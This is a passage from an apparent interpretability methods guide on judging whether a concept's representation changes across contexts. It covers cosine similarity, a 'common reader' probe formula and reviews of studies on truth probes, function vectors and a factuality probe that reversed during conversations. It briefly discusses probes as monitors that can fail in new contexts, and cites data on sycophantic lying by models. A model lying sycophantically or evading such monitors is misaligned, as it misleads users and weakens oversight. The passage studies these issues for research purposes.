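The result for B is the same by symmetry. In the worked case, the separation is 4.47 × √0.6 = 3.46, and Φ(1.73) is 96 per cent. No other direction gives a larger separation in its worse context. For any unit vector u, the separations u·δ_A and u·δ_B add up to at most the length of δ_A + δ_B, so the smaller one can't exceed half that length, which is D√((1 + c)/2).

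Orthogonal vectors have c = 0, so the common reader keeps 1/√2, or 71 per cent, of the separation. If a concept has a d' of 6 in each context, the common reader still has a d' of 4.2 and an accuracy of 98 per cent. Only a strongly negative cosine makes the loss severe. At c = −0.8 the common reader keeps 32 per cent, and at c = −1 it keeps nothing, because the two contexts then have opposite signals on the same axis. If the vectors differ in length, scaling them to the same length before adding them preserves the same fraction of the separation in each context, √((1 + c)/2).

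If one probe works in both contexts, it is easy to conclude wrongly that the contexts share a signal. In the worked case, the shared part has a length of only 2, and a probe along it alone is 84 per cent accurate. A probe along the sum of the two vectors does better because it also picks up some of each context's own part. When the vectors are orthogonal, all of that probe's accuracy comes from those separate parts.

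#### When the noise is uneven

The formula assumes equal noise in all directions, but real activations are far from that. If both contexts share an uneven noise covariance, the formula still holds if you whiten with that covariance and compute D and c from the whitened vectors. If the contexts have different covariances, it can fail completely. In the earlier example where the noise variances swap places, the mean differences have a cosine of 1, so the formula predicts no loss, but no single direction works well in both contexts.

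It is best to fit the common reader and measure its accuracy, using the formula only to judge in advance whether one is likely to exist. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of how much the noise matters in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained truth probes on different kinds of statement in Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100. The plain cosine between two probes explained 56 per cent of the variance in how well one probe worked on the other's data. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98 per cent. This is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts.

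#### Common readers in real models

Ying and colleagues also found a real case like the worked one. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each kind.

They take the joint probe's success as confirmation that the model has general truth directions. It does confirm that a single direction can read truth across domains, but by the formula, a joint probe can succeed even when the separate vectors share nothing. They acknowledge this themselves, suggesting that the general direction may be a superposition of domain-specific ones.

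Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, drew the opposite conclusion from similar data. They trained probes on seven question-answering tasks to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and probes trained on one task generally did badly on the others. They concluded that language models probably have several geometries of truth, which they call "irreconcilable". Yet one probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the task-specific ones.

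For m contexts with equal lengths and the same cosine c between every pair, the derivation above gives a separation of D·√((1 + (m − 1)c)/m). Seven orthogonal vectors would leave 38 per cent of D, and seven with pairwise cosines of 0.3 would leave 63 per cent. A small loss therefore suggests that the tasks share a lot, or that the noise is very uneven.

Azizian and colleagues also found that adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well as training one jointly. They took this as a sign of orthogonality, reasoning that overlapping directions would interfere with each other. But the formula shows that positive overlap helps the sum and only negative cosines interfere.

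Their most useful result for anyone building a monitor is that probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh. A single probe that works in two known contexts may therefore fail in a third.

### The verdict in the worked case

The three claims of change get different answers:

- **The class means.** They now differ along another direction. The corrected cosine is 0.20, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.17 to 0.23, and 80 per cent of the squared length of each mean difference lies outside the shared part.
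- **The best direction for reading the concept.** This has turned too, since the best probe direction is the mean difference when the noise is equal. Anyone who uses A's probe as a monitor in B needs a new one. But it would be wrong to say that no fixed probe reads the concept in both contexts.
- **The model's use of the concept.** None of the measurements so far settle this.

Finding one direction that can be used to read truth in every domain doesn't show that the model uses that direction. Ying and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measuring how much the log-probability of the correct answer exceeded that of a wrong one. Steering along domain-specific truth directions increased this margin by 0.05 on average, but steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The effects are small, and factual questions may favour the directions that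 came from factual data, but the general direction was still a poor way to make this model more truthful.

In the worked case, steering in B can show which direction the later layers use. A small push changes their response in proportion to its cosine with the direction they read, so two vectors of equal length should have these effects:

| Direction the later layers read in B | Cosine with A's vector | Cosine with B's vector | Effect of A's vector relative to B's |
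|---|---|---|---|
| A's mean difference | 1 | 0.20 | 5 times |
| The common reader | 0.77 | 0.77 | Equal |
| B's mean difference | 0.20 | 1 | One-fifth |

Estimation error weakens both vectors by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratios of their effects. The ratios may not hold for large pushes, where the model's response stops being proportional to the size of the push. If A's vector has a fifth of the effect of B's, the model probably reads the concept along B's direction there, which would support the claim that the model's use of the concept has changed.

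### From results to claims

| Result | Claim it supports | Cheapest next test |
|---|---|---|
| Low cosine, with a reliability close to chance | None | More examples in both contexts |
| Low cosine, but a corrected cosine near 1 | No sign that the class means have turned | None, unless the claim is about use |
| Low corrected cosine, but two datasets within A give one just as low | The vector depends on the choice of examples | The same texts in both contexts |
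| Mean differences agree, but probe directions do not | The noise changed and the signal stayed where it was | None, unless the claim is about use |
| Low corrected cosine; A's vector does badly in B; a fresh probe and a common reader do well | The class means have turned, but one fixed direction reads both contexts | Steering in B with both vectors at equal length |
| The same, except that the common reader does badly | No single probe reads both contexts, as far as these data show | More data for the joint fit, then the noise along each vector in both contexts |
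| A's vector ranks the classes in reverse in B | The signal along that direction has reversed | A fresh probe in B, then a common reader |
| A's vector and a fresh probe both do badly in B | This much data does not give a linear reader in B at this layer | The model's own accuracy on the concept in B |
| Both vectors steer equally well in B | Either one will do for steering in B | Deletion, if the claim is about what the model relies on |

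The first five steps cover every row except the last. Researchers can stop at the common reader if they only want a monitor that works in both contexts, but they have to continue if they want to say that the model "thinks about" the concept differently in each.

### Function vectors across prompt formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, ICLR 2026) is a good test of the procedure because it reports both near-orthogonal vectors for the same concept and the results of several interventions. The paper studies function vectors, which come from prompts that show a few worked examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and leave the model to continue. Earlier work had found that a few attention heads carry information about the task, and that adding their summed output to another prompt can make the model perform the task there.

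To find these heads, Opiełka and colleagues scrambled the examples in a prompt and replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. They then measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They used seven relations, such as antonym and singular–plural, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination, 1,050 in total, on four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open questions and multiple choice.

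#### What the cosine measured

The vectors were computed the same way in every format, as the first step requires. But a function vector is a plain sum of head outputs, not a mean difference, so it includes everything those heads produce in a given format, whatever the relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90. If that average covers different relations, as the clustering by format suggests, about nine-tenths of each vector's squared length comes from a component that all the relations in a format share.

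That leaves about a tenth for the relation itself. If the antonym part were identical in open questions and multiple choice, and the format parts were orthogonal, the cosine between the two antonym vectors would be only about 0.1. We would therefore expect the vectors to be nearly orthogonal whether or not the representation of "antonym" changed.

The easiest next test, which needs no new data, is to subtract each format's average vector over the seven relations from that format's vectors and recompute the cosines, with reliabilities from split halves. The resulting "antonym" vector is the difference between antonym prompts and the rest, which is much closer to a mean difference than the original vector is.

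#### Which steps they ran

Opiełka and colleagues didn't estimate reliability from split halves. The 0.90 is a cosine between vectors from single prompts, so it suggests that sampling error matters little for the whole vector. It doesn't measure the reliability of the small part that differs between relations.

Two checks ruled out some simpler explanations. The vectors still clustered by format when the multiple-choice prompts asked for a word instead of a letter, and when the vectors were built from just three heads that ranked among the ten most important in every format.

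They argue in an appendix that a shared concept should occupy a consistent subspace, which the cosine would detect. They conclude from the near-orthogonality that these heads hold no linearly accessible, format-independent version of the concept, but they didn't fit a reader across formats. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the common-reader formula shows that even orthogonal mean differences have a common reader. These vectors are also not mean differences. A classifier trained to pick out the antonym vectors in all three formats would test the claim directly.

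#### What the interventions add

The steering results are more informative than the cosine. Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that mixed two tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French. The model normally completed these with a French translation. For the word "salty", the antonym vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions raised the probabilities of the first fragments of French words for "sweet" by 31 and 27 points. The vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

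So the vectors are not interchangeable for steering, and some of the difference comes from the format. But the French vector still produced antonyms, so it seems to encode the antonym relation as well as the language.

They also moved head outputs between formats. The table shows the largest average gain in the probability of the right answer that moving any single head's output produced in Llama 3.1 70B.

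| Outputs taken from | Inserted into | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Open questions, English | 0.23 |
| Multiple choice | Open questions, French | 0.12 |
| Open questions, English | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| Open questions, French | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

Outputs from multiple-choice prompts therefore carry something that helps the model on open questions, even though the function vectors for the two formats are nearly orthogonal. The tiny gains on multiple choice from open-question outputs are harder to interpret without knowing how much any single head can help in multiple choice.

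Opiełka and colleagues then looked for other heads, whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats. They summed these heads' outputs to get what they call concept vectors. Steering with the antonym concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when the vector was built from English questions, 54 from French questions and 35 from multiple choice. An earlier preprint, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), reports that concept vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open questions and multiple choice. The researchers chose the heads for this similarity, so the steering results are better evidence than the similarity figures.

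The two recipes would lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about the same model. The paper supports the claim that the vectors driving the model's performance depend on the format. It doesn't show that the model represents the relation differently in each format, and the concept vectors are evidence that at least one representation stays the same across formats.

Other steering studies also suggest that cosines predict little about this kind of transfer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors on 4,032 ordered pairs of prompt templates, covering 12 tasks and six models. Once the task was known, the cosine between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 more percentage points of the variance in transfer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measured how steering for one behaviour affects another in 1,176 ordered cases. The cosine had a rank correlation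 of 0.29 with the effect, but only 0.04 when signs were ignored, so it weakly predicted the direction of an effect and barely predicted its size.

### A fixed probe that reversed during a conversation

The conversation study by Lampinen and colleagues provides a different kind of evidence because it follows one fixed probe. That probe also reversed in a second conversation, in which the model talked about spiritual powers and described itself as a god. Because the comparison uses only one probe direction, sampling error in a second vector can't explain the reversal. A change in the noise could lower the probe's accuracy, but it couldn't reverse the sign of the average gap between factual and non-factual answers.

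The pattern also has good controls. The reversal appeared as soon as factuality became reliably readable, about a third of the way through the model, and the ordering of the conditions stayed the same in later layers. The model's own accuracy on questions about the conversation's topic fell from 77.8 per cent to 0, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99 to 95. After one more exchange, in which the user asked the model to review its earlier replies for problems, the probe's scores moved partly back.

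*Don't Ask* (2026) used another check that suits conversations. Before accepting a drift in probe scores for states such as wellbeing, the researchers tested whether the probes still separated models instructed to be at opposite extremes of the state. On turns 2 to 10, the separation was positive in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and significant in 31. Lampinen and colleagues' stable scores on general questions serve the same purpose, although they don't show that the probe is valid for questions on the conversation's topic.

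Even after such a reversal, the concept might still be readable along one direction both before and during the conversation. If the new mean difference had a cosine of −0.2 with the original, that direction could keep 63 per cent of the separation.

An experiment in the same paper suggests that this might happen. A factuality probe trained only on plain questions reversed after a prompt that declared "opposite day", so the researchers trained their main probe on both kinds of question. The main probe therefore works in both contexts, although it too reversed in the longer conversations.

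Repeating the repair for those conversations may need more questions. The reported accuracies on the questions about consciousness (86.4, 45.5 and 36.4 per cent) are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that the set has 22 questions or a multiple of 22. That could be too few to estimate a direction in thousands of dimensions.

The steering results also show that a probe can reverse without the effect of steering reversing too. The factuality probe reversed in both the conversation about spiritual powers and the one about the model's consciousness. A steering vector that pushed the model towards answering "yes" with no preceding conversation had the opposite effect after the first conversation, but its usual effect after the second. The comparison is imperfect, because the steering direction came from the token before the answer and the probe from the answer itself.

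The conversation study therefore has stronger evidence that an old reader gives wrong answers in a new context, while the function-vector study has stronger evidence about how its vectors affect the model's output. Neither study fitted the common reader that would show whether one fixed direction works in both contexts.

### What to report beside the cosine

Besides the items listed earlier for any cosine, a claim that a representation changed should come with:

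- which claim it is: about the class means, the best direction for reading the concept, or the model's use of it;
- whether the recipe removes what all concepts in a context share;
- the score of A's vector in B with a refitted threshold as well as the old one;
- the score of one probe fitted on both contexts, given separately for each;
- the steering effect of both vectors, or a statement that nobody tested it.
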